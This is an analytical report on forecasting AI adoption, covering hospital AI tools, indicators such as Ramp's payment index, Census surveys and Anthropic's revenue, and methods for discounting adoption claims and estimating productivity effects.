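Hospitals installed some AI tools more widely than others largely because those tools fit their existing systems. Epic's sepsis model came from the company that already supplied the hospital's records software, while Watson needed a link to those records that nobody rebuilt. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with Epic's records system were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than hospitals with another supplier's, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. But tools that fit weren't always used. Many doctors ignored the sepsis alerts, even though the alerts appeared in software they used all day.

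Use seems to depend more on how easily a doctor can check the output. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that AI scribes' notes "occasionally" contained significant inaccuracies, but they were well placed to catch them because they had taken part in the conversation a few minutes before reading the draft. Checking a sepsis alert means evaluating a patient, and about seven of every eight checks prompted by Epic's first version found no sepsis. Watson's advice would have been hardest to check in the community hospitals that were supposed to benefit most, because their doctors lacked the specialist knowledge it was meant to supply.

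LumineticsCore doesn't easily fit this explanation, because it diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images and was the second most billed AI product in the claims data. However, its task is narrow, and patients with a positive result go on to a specialist who can find false alarms, although missed cases get no such check.

Funding affected each tool differently. Makers of billable devices depend on insurers, and the two procedures with the most claims both had a national Medicare rate. Note-drafting tools spread without a billing code of their own in the claims study, so healthcare AI doesn't always need insurers' payments to spread. At MD Anderson, the auditors found that contractors were paid whether or not they completed the original work. If they had been paid per use, spending would have stayed close to zero, and the lack of clinical use would have been visible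 in the accounts years before the audit.

The effect of liability is harder to assess. Doctors made the final decision with Watson, as they do with sepsis alerts and draft notes, so liability can't explain why these tools fared so differently. It may matter more for products that act without a doctor, but one successful product, an eye test, is too little evidence to judge by.

Another, simpler explanation is that the technology got better. The Watson project ended years before the language models behind today's note-drafting tools existed. In the 2025 survey, 41 percent of hospitals said they used AI to recommend treatments, one of the things Watson was supposed to do. The category is loose and could include fairly basic software. Still, a forecaster who concluded from the MD Anderson audit that hospitals wouldn't use AI for treatment decisions would have been wrong within a decade.

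Newer uses of AI offer a way to test whether ease of checking affects adoption. A doctor can read a draft message to a patient in seconds, but has to go back through a long chart to check a summary of it properly. In 2025, 42 percent of hospitals used AI to draft patient messages, while 26 to 33 percent used it to summarise charts when patients moved to new staff or another setting. The difference fits this idea, but 77 percent of the hospitals that drafted messages with AI relied solely on their records supplier's tool, so convenience could explain it just as well. A fairer test would use hospitals that got both tools from the same supplier, and would measure how often staff used each one.

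## Which leading indicators have tracked real use

A leading indicator is a current measure that helps predict later use. Forecasters need such measures because few deployments leave records as good as a hospital's. In the year to October 2026, the share of firms paying for AI in one company's customer data was more than twice the share reporting AI use to the Census Bureau, but the two shares grew at almost the same pace. AI developers' revenue grew much faster than either share because it depends mostly on how much the heaviest users spend. US AI use has not yet had a lasting fall, so none of these measures has been shown to predict one.

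### Five tests of an indicator

A good indicator would meet five conditions:

1. It moves early. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey is large and representative, but Goldschlag notes that its data on AI use are two years old when they come out.
2. It measures behaviour, such as paying for a tool, rather than talk.
3. Its definition stays the same, so that a higher number means more use.
4. Its sample is known, so that a forecaster can tell whom the number describes.
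5. It has predicted a later outcome. This test is weak while almost every measure of AI is rising, because any series that goes up will seem to predict the others. A turning point would be a much better test.

| Indicator | Early reading | What followed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business payments | 43.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September 2025 | 55.9% a year later | The customers aren't typical firms |
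| Developers' revenue | Anthropic's sales were running at $4 billion a year in July 2025 | $19.7 billion over the next 12 months | A few customers account for much of it |
| Worker surveys | 12%, 16% and 30% of workers used AI in three surveys in 2024 | 19%, 21% and 36% a year later | The levels disagree |
| Usage logs | Coding and writing were about half of Claude use in a 2025 study | A fair check needs surveys that ask about the same tasks | They give shares of one product's use |
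| Job postings | Demand for workers in jobs exposed to AI fell after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 | Later studies found that the fall began before the release | Many other things affect hiring |
| Mentions on earnings calls | 58% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in mid-2025 | Reported use at large firms rose by over 10 points between January and October 2026 | Talk costs nothing |
| Capital spending | Anthropic disclosed a $125.2 billion equipment lease in October 2026 | Too recent to judge | It measures expected use |

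### Business payments

The Ramp AI Index measures AI adoption using the corporate card and bill payments that Ramp processes. A business counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service, which Ramp identifies from merchant names and receipt line items. The adoption rate was 55.9 percent in September 2026 and 56.8 percent in October.

The index has tracked the pace of adoption well over the past year. Ramp's rate was 45 percent in November 2025, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the rise to 56.8 percent by October 2026 implies a slope of

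[ln(0.568/0.432) − ln(0.45/0.55)] / 0.92 ≈ 0.5 per year,

about the same as the BTOS slope over almost the same months.

Goldschlag argues that Ramp's data can't show national trends at all without reweighting. That looks too strict for this period, but a single match over 11 months could be luck. Ramp's sample has also grown, from over 30,000 businesses in spring 2025 to more than 85,000 now. If the newer customers are less keen on AI, the index understates growth among the firms it has covered throughout.

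Ramp's *Ara Answers* makes the bolder claim that the company's skew towards early adopters is an advantage because it shows where the economy may be heading. The BTOS can be used to test this. Ramp's index was at 26 percent in January 2025, a level the BTOS rate had nearly reached 21 months later. The index took eight months to rise from there to 43.8 percent. If other firms are following the same path, the BTOS rate should be about 44 percent in June 2027, compared with only about 31 percent if it keeps growing with a slope of 0.5.

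The index is less reliable for individual vendors than for the overall adoption rate. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported from Ramp's data that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in April, by 34.4 to 32.3 percent of businesses. Ramp then revised its method to capture more enterprise spending. In the first revised release, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Anthropic had risen 2.5 points to 41 percent and OpenAI had slipped 0.1 to 39.5. Those changes imply that OpenAI still led the month before, by 39.6 to 38.5 percent, so under the revised method Anthropic seems not to have overtaken it in April. For the overall rate, Ramp's current figures still give 43.8 percent for September 2025, as it reported at the time.

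Figures for recent months also change as late transactions arrive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the top 1 percent of firms by AI spending had cut their monthly spending per employee by 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But the July figure had already been revised up from about $7,400, while the August figure was a first estimate. Comparing first estimates gives a fall of under 3 percent. Ramp now puts August at $8,568, higher than the July figure in that report, so spending may not have fallen.

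### What Ramp's sample leaves out

The index covers only Ramp customers. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) says that Ramp's customers are more "tech-forward" than typical US businesses, yet lists among its key findings that more than half of US businesses pay for AI.

The St. Louis Fed has repeated the mistake. In October 2026 it added 14 of Ramp's series to FRED, its public database, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) said that "more than half of all businesses" had paid for AI in September. The series titles correctly refer to "Ramp Businesses". The post also warns that the data miss free tools and AI features inside other software, and it refers readers to separate notes on how well Ramp represents US business. But anyone who reads only the post's takeaway will get a rate more than twice the official one.

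Firm size explains little of the difference:

| Firm size in Ramp's data | Ramp, September 2026 | BTOS average to early October, nearest size classes |
|---|---|---|
| Small (1–24 employees) | 50.0% | 21–23% |
| Medium (25–99) | 62.5% | 24–28% |
| Large (100 or more) | 65.7% | 34–41% |

Even if every US business were small, Ramp's figures would imply a national rate of 50 percent, so reweighting by size can remove at most 6 points of the gap of more than 30 points between Ramp and the Census Bureau. Industry mix doesn't explain the gap either, because it also appears within industries. In spring 2026, 44 percent of retailers in Ramp's data paid for AI, while the Census Bureau found that around 14 percent of retailers used it. In finance, the figures were 68 and 34 percent.

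That leaves two likely causes. Firms that choose Ramp are probably keener on new software than others of the same size in the same industry. Ramp also counts a firm as using AI if one employee has a subscription, while whoever fills in the Census form may not know about that subscription or may not consider it use by the business.

Ramp argues that its index is, if anything, too low, because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. That is a good argument about Ramp's own customers, but they are not typical of US businesses. The comparison with the BTOS suggests their unusual makeup raises the index, as an estimate for all US businesses, by more than the missing free use lowers it.

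The BTOS estimate may be too low, though. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) looked at a European survey that names eight AI technologies and found that five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it in production. Applying the European pattern to the 7 percent of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025 gave an estimate of 34 percent for any purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, it got 17 percent. The Fed economists think a single general question still misses some use. If they are right, the share of US businesses using AI could be well above 25 percent and still below Ramp's 56 percent.

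### AI developers' revenue

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Usage-based sales brought in 80 percent of that revenue, much of it without a long-term commitment, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The revenue therefore responds to changes in use faster than revenue from seat sales does.

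Developers often publish a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, a run rate is far above past revenue and can be far below future revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's July 2025 run rate at $4 billion. The company took in about $19.7 billion over the next 12 months.

The company's own projections for 2026 were also too low, but by much less. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in the June quarter. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion. The forecast wasn't hard to make, because two of the quarter's three months were over when Anthropic filed its draft papers.

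| Forecast for Anthropic | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $10.9 billion in revenue in the June 2026 quarter | $11.6 billion | 6% too low |
| A run rate above $50 billion by the end of July 2026 | $65 billion, by an outside estimate | Met, with $15 billion to spare |
| Run rate keeps doubling every six weeks after late May 2026 | $80 billion at the end of October, by the same estimate | About $600 billion if it had continued, over seven times too high |

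The outside estimates come from Sacra, a research firm. The last row is an extrapolation, not a company forecast. MediaPost reported that the run rate had reached $47 billion and was doubling roughly every six weeks. The rise from $9 billion at the end of 2025 implies a doubling time of about nine weeks, and even at that pace the run rate would have reached roughly $270 billion by the end of October. But quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the June quarter to 47 percent in the next. A forecaster who accepted the company's projections would have done better than one who distrusted them, and one who extrapolated the growth rate would have done worst.

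Outside analysts' initial forecasts were also too low. S&P Global (2026) found that their forecasts of 2025 revenue from AI-related business at ten large companies rose by $29.7 billion during the year.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). Checking this forecast requires revenue figures that cover the same period and follow the same accounting rules for both companies. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's gross accounting makes its sales look larger than those of companies that report net figures. If a cloud company sells $100 of Claude and keeps $20, Anthropic's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue goes through cloud marketplaces, so if they keep 20 percent,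 switching from gross to net accounting would reduce its total by about a tenth.

Revenue is a poor guide to how many firms use AI. Anthropic's revenue in the September 2026 quarter was about 12 times what it was a year earlier, but the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose less than fourfold, from about 12 to 44 percent. If those paying customers are typical, Anthropic's average customer spent more than three times as much as a year earlier. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, or some $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

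Falling prices cause the opposite error, making spending understate the growth in use. In the four weeks to 23 October, the volume of tokens bought by a sample of Ramp's customers rose by 37 percent while their spending rose by 9 percent. Revenue also excludes the value of free use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it, and most of the tools were free or nearly free.

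### Worker surveys and usage logs

Surveys of workers show different levels of AI use but fairly similar growth. In three surveys that Goldschlag lists with readings a year apart, use rose from 30 to 36 percent (Hartley and colleagues), from 16 to 21 percent (Pew) and from 12 to 19 percent (Gallup). On the logistic scale these are slopes of 0.3 to 0.5 per year, and the roughly 10-point rise in the Real-Time Population Survey falls in the same range. A forecaster can therefore estimate growth from several surveys, but should take the starting level from one whose question matches the forecast.

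Worker surveys also indicated early that the Census figures for firms were too low. When 35 to 40 percent of workers reported using AI, the Census Bureau's BTOS showed only 5 to 7 percent of firms using it. According to the St. Louis Fed, several early papers took the low figure as a sign of slow diffusion. Results from the broader Census question later showed that much of the gap came from the original wording.

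Usage logs record what people do with a product in more detail than any survey can. According to Goldschlag's summary, the first Anthropic Economic Index study found that software development and writing made up about half of Claude use, and that 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies of their own products.

These studies mostly report shares, which can fall while use grows. If coding drops from 40 to 30 percent of a product's use while total use triples, the amount of coding has more than doubled. The logs also cover only one developer's users, and changes in who they are can look like changes in how people work. One fair test would check whether the most common tasks in the 2025 logs are the ones for which workers reported the most growth in later surveys. The Census household survey already asks about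 11 tasks, so repeating it would help.

### Job postings, earnings calls and capital spending

Job postings for people to install AI can indicate adoption, and a drop in postings for junior staff can indicate its effects. According to Goldschlag, Hosseini and Lichtinger used postings to measure both and found that firms hiring "GenAI integrators" then hired fewer junior staff. Other research has generally weakened the case that AI caused such declines. Two studies, one using postings and the other career profiles and unemployment claims, found that the decline in jobs exposed to AI began before ChatGPT came out. A third found that working from home predicted falls in early-career hiring better than AI did.

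Job postings may understate how fast AI use is spreading. Gupta and Kumar fitted a curve to them with a slope of 0.13, about a quarter of the recent slope in the BTOS. But their model concerns AI agents and the exposure of jobs, so this isn't a direct test.

Mentions of AI on earnings calls don't measure whether companies use it. Voronoi reported, from a Goldman Sachs analysis, that a record 58 percent of S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI in the latest earnings season. At the time, Census data appeared to show large firms using AI less, but their use later grew, so the mentions were a better guide than the Census dip in this case. One success is weak evidence that mentions predict use, because executives also talk about technologies that never become widely used.

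Capital spending shows what investors and AI companies expect. The equipment lease in Anthropic's filing costs about $25 billion a year for five years, while all of the company's computing cost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic evidently expects far more use, but it must pay even if demand doesn't grow. The capital spending figures in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) exclude leases, so they omit commitments like this one.

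### The Apollo chart of September 2025

On 7 September 2025, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, published his chart showing large firms' AI use slipping from 14 to 12 percent in the BTOS. In the post, as quoted in beSpacific's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, Slok wrote both that adoption "has been declining" at these firms and that the data were "starting to show a slowdown". These claims differ, because a slowdown would mean that use was still growing.

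Three days later, Lichtenberg (2025) expanded the claim in *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, connecting the chart with the MIT report about failing pilots under a headline that said big companies were "backpedaling" on AI. But one of the article's sources, Kelly Monahan of the freelance marketplace Upwork, told the magazine that businesses weren't abandoning AI.

Ramp's index then also fell, by 0.7 points in September, according to Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025). In late November, Apollo's *AI adoption rates starting to flatten out across all firm sizes* (2025) used both sources. Ramp's index was flat that month, but it rose by 1.6 points in December, the biggest monthly increase since April, and passed 50 percent in March.

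Large firms' rate rose from 12 to around 30 percent over the following months, but this doesn't prove that Slok was wrong, because the change in the Census question could account for the whole increase. Willison's averages then rose by more than 10 points between January and October 2026, when the question's wording didn't change, so the summer of 2025 wasn't the start of a lasting retreat.

### How to read a short decline

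Small declines are common in noisy data even when use is growing quickly. About 440 firms with 250 or more employees answer each round of the BTOS. With 35 percent of them using AI, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, while the true rate among firms of this size rose by only about 0.6 points per round in 2026. Sampling error would make roughly two in five rounds show a decline from the previous one.

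Slok reduced this problem by averaging six surveys. At 2025 rates, the margin of error for the difference between two such averages with no surveys in common was about 1.8 points. A fall of 2 points slightly exceeds that, so large firms' adoption may really have paused. But the chart had seven lines, and a dip in one of them is less surprising than a dip in a line chosen in advance.

Ramp's data gave the best reason for doubt at the time because it showed a different pattern. In September 2025, Ramp found that adoption was falling among small and medium-sized businesses and rising among large ones. The two sources dipped at about the same time but differed on which firms were cutting back, so they were weak evidence of a general retreat. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, suggested that the dip might be temporary because more companies were keeping their subscriptions, and the dip did prove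 temporary.

A forecaster who had frozen Ramp's rate at 43.8 percent would have been 12 points too low a year later. It's safer to keep the existing trend in the forecast until two separate averages have fallen and a second source shows a decline in the same kind of firm. A real retreat would also start with a small dip, so a forecaster following this rule would recognise it a few months late, but that is usually a smaller error than reversing the forecast every time the rate falls.

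### Which indicator suits which purpose

| Purpose | Best choice | Useful addition | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many firms or workers use AI | BTOS for firms, repeated surveys for workers | Ramp's index, for changes in pace | Fairly firm |
| Intensity: how much they use it | Workers' days or hours of use; spending per employee | Developers' revenue, allowing for prices | Moderate |
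| Persistence: whether they keep using it | Share of customers who keep paying | Usage-based revenue | Tentative |
| Economic effect: what changes as a result | AI use matched to firms' payroll and sales records | Usage logs and job postings, to show where to look | Weak |

The ranking for reach is the most certain because it depends mainly on who is in each sample. Firms' own plans have a longer record as a forecast of the national rate six months ahead than anything in the table. Ramp's index is most useful when official data are late, as they were during the government shutdown in autumn 2025.

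Average spending is a misleading measure of how intensively firms use AI, because a few firms spend far more than the rest. In September 2026 the median paying firm in Ramp's data spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median firm in the top 1 percent spent $9,568, about 600 times as much. AI developers' revenue mostly tracks spending by that top 1 percent. Hours of use are a better measure than revenue of how far AI has spread into ordinary work. Paid seats can help for a single product if the vendor also reports how many people use them.

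Ramp's retention figures are the best evidence on persistence, but they don't measure 12-month renewal. Barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribed at the end of that year, compared with more than 80 percent in 2024. A company that signed up in November had to stay only a few weeks to count as retained. Following each month's new customers for a full year would give a renewal rate that forecasters could use directly.

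None of the seven indicators measures economic effects well. Ramp reports that revenue more than doubled between November 2022 and December 2025 among the quarter of its customers that spent the most on AI, and grew by 15 percent among those that spent nothing on it. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT, which makes the comparison more convincing, but companies that are doing well can also afford more AI. Goldschlag recommends matching firms' answers in Census surveys to records of their hiring and departures, which would let researchers compare AI users with similar firms. Billing records can serve the same purpose for narrower questions, as they did for medical AI.

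The ranking is based entirely on a period when AI use kept growing. A downturn could change it, because retention and usage-based revenue might fall first.

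## How to discount an adoption claim in a forecast

Indicators such as the BTOS and Ramp's index describe whole populations of firms. Forecasting real use from a single announcement requires a discount, which is a correction to the claim's level or timing. The right correction, which is sometimes upwards, depends on how far the deployment has already progressed and how widely the technology has spread. Cutting every claim by the same percentage is the simplest method, but it ignores these differences and is usually wrong.

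The work has five steps:

1. Restate the claim as a quantity that someone could measure on a stated date.
2. Pick a reference class, a set of earlier, similar claims with known outcomes.
3. Estimate each stage between the claim and real use.
4. Set a range.
5. Name the data that will update the forecast.

"Company X is deploying AI to 50,000 staff" can't be judged right or wrong until someone decides what to count. One measurable version is how much working time X's staff spend using the tool in December 2027, in full-time equivalents. Ten people who each use it for a tenth of their time make one full-time equivalent. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give a good example of how to word such a question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They asked experts what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist on three dates, and named the St. Louis Fed's survey as the source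 for the actual figures. They also stated in advance what they would do if the survey gave a range or was discontinued.

The reference class should first match the claim's stage. The 46 percent abandonment rate from 451 Research, for instance, suits only pilots. After that, the choice is a compromise between having enough cases and having similar ones. "Pilots at large companies" includes many cases that barely resemble the deployment being forecast, while "Gemini rollouts at Indian IT services companies" includes almost no cases at all.

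### The stage method

The stage method multiplies the announced number by the share that survives each step:

real use = announced users × chance of production × chance of survival × share active × share of work time

With illustrative inputs for company X, that gives

50,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1,200 full-time equivalents of AI-assisted work.

The tool has a 60 percent chance of reaching production use and, if it does, an 80 percent chance of still running on the forecast date. Half of the staff use it in a typical week, for a tenth of their working time.

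FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the RPS worker survey that generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and saved 2.2 percent of all work hours. At that ratio, 1,200 full-time equivalents of assisted work would save about 420, so the claim doesn't mean that AI does 1,200 people's jobs.

The estimate of 1,200 full-time equivalents is also an average over many similar announcements. For a single company, the same inputs imply a 52 percent chance that nobody is using the tool on the forecast date and a 48 percent chance of 2,500 full-time equivalents. A forecast for one deployment should report those two outcomes, because 1,200 isn't close to either.

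The share of work time has the best national data of the four inputs. In the same RPS figures, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. If weekly users work average hours and do nearly all of the AI-assisted work, they use AI for about 16 percent of their work time (6.3 / 39.2). Survey answers from 2024 ranged from 6 percent to nearly a quarter, according to HR Dive. The 0.1 in the example is therefore on the low side.

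The last two inputs give another reason to think so. If half of the staff use AI for a tenth of their work time, they use it for 5 percent of all staff hours. That is less than the average for US workers, many of whom have no licence and do manual work. Staff at an office-based company who have just received a new tool should probably be above that average. Raising the share of work time to 0.16 raises the result to 1,920.

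The two inputs must also use the same definition of an active user. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a February 2026 Gallup poll in which 50 percent of employees used AI at work at some point in a year and 13 percent used it daily. Multiplying that 50 percent by the 16 percent of hours that are assisted among weekly users would give 8 percent of all hours, well above the measured 6.3 percent, because it counts people who tried AI once or twice as weekly users.

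Survival has the weakest evidence, and the 0.8 is a guess.

### Setting a range when the stages are correlated

The table changes one input at a time. The limits for work time come from the range of survey answers from 2024, and the limits for the other inputs are judgements.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of production | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 800 to 1,600 |
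| Chance of survival | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 900 to 1,425 |
| Share active | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 720 to 2,160 |
| Share of work time | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 720 to 2,880 |
| All four together | | | | 216 to 8,208 |

The share of work time makes the most difference, and company announcements hardly ever mention it.

The overall range should be wider if the inputs move together. Suppose each of the four input ranges has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. If the inputs are independent, a high value for one will often offset a low value for another, so the overall 80 percent range is roughly 500 to 3,500. If they all rise and fall together, it is the full 216 to 8,208.

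In practice, the rates at each stage of adoption are correlated, because a company that trains its staff and picks a tool that suits their work is likely to do better at every stage. In a 2024 survey described in St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), 52 percent of people who used generative AI every workday spent an hour or more a day on it, compared with 7.3 percent of occasional users. The researchers later revised their 2024 results. The St. Louis Fed study of workers' tasks also found that experienced users had adopted AI for more of their tasks. Its explanation is that learning to use AI takes a one-off effort, after which people apply it to other tasks. If so, both the share of people who are active users and the share of work time spent using AI should rise as a deployment gets older.

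Correlation between the inputs changes the central estimate as well as the range. Suppose half of all announcements come from keen companies, with inputs of 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.15, and half from reluctant ones, with inputs of 0.3, 0.65, 0.2 and 0.05. The averages are the same 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 used above. Multiplying each group's inputs separately gives 5,130 full-time equivalents for the keen companies and about 100 for the reluctant ones. The true average is therefore about 2,600, more than twice the 1,200 that comes from multiplying the averages.

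The remedy is to estimate each stage using only the deployments that passed the previous one. The active share should come from tools that are still running, where keen companies are over-represented. In this example, doing so raises the active share from 0.5 to 0.69 and the share of work time from 0.1 to 0.14.

### Naming the data in advance

A forecaster should decide beforehand which figures will change the forecast, because surveys disagree and someone who chooses among them afterwards can find support for almost any view. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, Gallup and the RPS show AI use at work still rising towards 50 percent, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows a fall.

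For company X, the most useful new figures would be the number of licences issued and the share of holders active in a given week. Suppose X reports 40,000 licences in production after six months, with 70 percent of holders active. The chance of production is now 1, and the forecast becomes 40,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 2,240. This is almost double the original forecast, even though X has issued fewer licences than it announced. For national comparisons, the St. Louis Fed's *FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* introduced 137 series from the RPS, some broken down by industry and occupation.

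### Calibrating on past claims

A forecaster who has a set of past claims and their outcomes doesn't need to estimate every stage. They can fit a line to the pairs:

logit(outcome) = a + b × logit(claim)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every forecast between 0 and 100 percent. If a = 0 and b = 1, past claims were right on average. If b = 1 and a is below zero, the odds of the actual outcomes were lower than claimed, by the same factor for every claim. If b is above 1, the line is steeper, so low claims need a larger cut than high claims, and high claims may even need to be raised.

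Firms' six-month plans in the BTOS provide five pairs, from autumn 2023 to spring 2026. With the last plan set at its upper limit of 23 percent, the fit gives a ≈ 0.17 and b ≈ 1.12. A plan of 5 percent then becomes a forecast of 4.2 percent, and a plan of 20 percent stays at 20. This very mild discount is consistent with Highfill and Samuels's finding that plans missed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

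Five pairs are too few to rely on. The low plans were also the earliest, so the fit can't show whether firms overstate their plans when few of them use a technology or got better at planning over time. The pairs also describe firms' own plans across the whole economy, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the same a and b to vendors' announcements.

Small samples can also make adoption figures jump from quarter to quarter. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share of assisted hours in science occupations was 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7 percent two quarters later and 10.1 percent in the quarter after that. FRED's figure for administrative and support services rose from 1.6 to 8.2 percent in half a year. Some of this may be real growth, but Poleg, who charts time savings by industry from the same survey, attributes similar jumps to small sub-samples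 and uses three-quarter averages.

Another solution is to pull each small group's figure towards the average of its reference class:

estimate = w × group's figure + (1 − w) × class average

The weight w is the variance of true differences between groups divided by that variance plus the sampling variance. If groups truly differ by about 3 points and the sampling error is also 3 points, w is one half. With a national average of about 6 percent, the 12.7 percent for science occupations becomes 9.4, which is closer than the raw figure to the next quarter's 10.1. In administrative services, the method would have done worse than the raw figure, raising the 2.9 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to 4.3 when the next reading was 1.6.

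Success rates need the same treatment. Of the four IT services firms in Microsoft's December 2025 announcement, three are known to have passed the promised number of licences. Three out of four is 75 percent, but four cases are very few. In the 451 Research survey, 54 percent of projects survived from proof of concept to broad adoption. If a forecaster gives that rate the weight of ten cases, the estimate is

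(3 + 10 × 0.54) / (4 + 10) = 0.60,

the chance of production in the example above. Counting the fourth firm as a success would make it 0.67. The weight of ten is a judgement, and with a hundred announcements to go on it would hardly matter.

### Claims that are late rather than too large

Many adoption claims come true later than stated. On a logistic curve with growth rate g, a delay of d years multiplies the odds of adoption (users divided by eventual users who haven't started yet) by exp(−gd). This lowers the number of users by almost the same factor when adoption is far below its ceiling, but hardly changes it near the ceiling.

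The table assumes a ceiling of 100 percent, g = 0.5 per year and a claim that puts the midpoint in 2030. With a two-year delay, exp(−gd) is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

| Year | As claimed | Two years late | Cut due to the delay | Claim after a fixed 60 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| 2028 | 27% | 12% | 56% | 11% |
| 2030 | 50% | 27% | 46% | 20% |
| 2032 | 73% | 50% | 32% | 29% |
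| 2034 | 88% | 73% | 17% | 35% |
| 2036 | 95% | 88% | 8% | 38% |

A fixed cut of 60 percent looks very successful in 2026 and 2028, but by 2036 it makes the forecast 50 points too low. This mistake is easy to make because the forecaster would have had good evidence for the cut when choosing it.

The delay method fails if the claim was wrong about the ceiling. If only 38 percent will ever use the technology, a forecast of 88 percent for 2036 is far too high. A forecaster who thinks the two explanations are equally likely could average the forecasts to get 63 percent, but should publish both 38 and 88, since neither explanation implies a figure near 63.

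The delay to assume depends on the reference class. Firms' plans from autumn 2023 came true 6 to 14 months late. At a growth rate of g = 0.5 per year, that delay cuts early adoption levels by 22 to 44 percent.

The delay and calibration methods overlap. With a ceiling of 100 percent, a constant delay in claims about similar technologies would appear in the calibration fit as b = 1 and a = −gd. Someone who has already corrected a claim with a fitted line therefore shouldn't also delay it by two years.

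### From adoption to productivity

The economist Daron Acemoglu published a much-cited formula in 2024 for turning adoption into an economic forecast. In the journal version, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, bases it on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain in total productivity equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Splitting the share affected into two parts gives

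productivity gain = exposed tasks × share adopted × cost saving.

His inputs are now mainly of historical interest. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, traces the share of exposed tasks, about 20 percent, to a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, and the share adopted, 23 percent of those, to a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues. The exposure estimates were for GPT-4, a model that is several generations old. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put Acemoglu's result at around 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which implies a cost saving of about 15 percent:

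0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7 percent over ten years.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling the share adopted to 46 percent doubles the gain to 1.4 percent, or 0.14 points a year. Even if companies adopted AI for every exposed task, the gain would be only 3 percent, or 0.3 points a year. So if the other inputs stay the same, misjudging adoption announcements can change the forecast by at most 0.3 points a year.

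Most later estimates are higher. Karger and colleagues report estimates of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year from Aghion and Bunel and 0.25 to 0.6 from Filippucci and colleagues. Acemoglu's formula can't produce the upper end of either range with his other inputs, so those higher figures depend on more exposed tasks, larger savings or effects that the formula omits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that he claims to cover AI's whole economic impact but leaves out the most important channels. Faster research may be one of them. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

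Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but adds an adoption timeline based on the spread of the web and cloud computing. It projects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, about twice his figure. Adding a timeline also makes the length of a delay matter. With Acemoglu's exposure and cost-saving estimates and the curve in the table above, a two-year delay in adoption cuts the 2030 gain from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, but the 2036 gain only from 2.9 to 2.6 percent.

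The adoption share in a forecast has to be a share of exposed work. The latest BTOS rate under the old wording, 24.6 percent, is a share of firms, so it can't be used to update Acemoglu's 23 percent. The share of hours worked with AI assistance, 6.3 percent, is a closer match. If all of those hours were spent on the 20 percent of tasks that are exposed, AI would already be assisting about 30 percent of exposed work. That would be more than Acemoglu assumed for a decade, though "assisted" could mean no more than a quick question to a chatbot.

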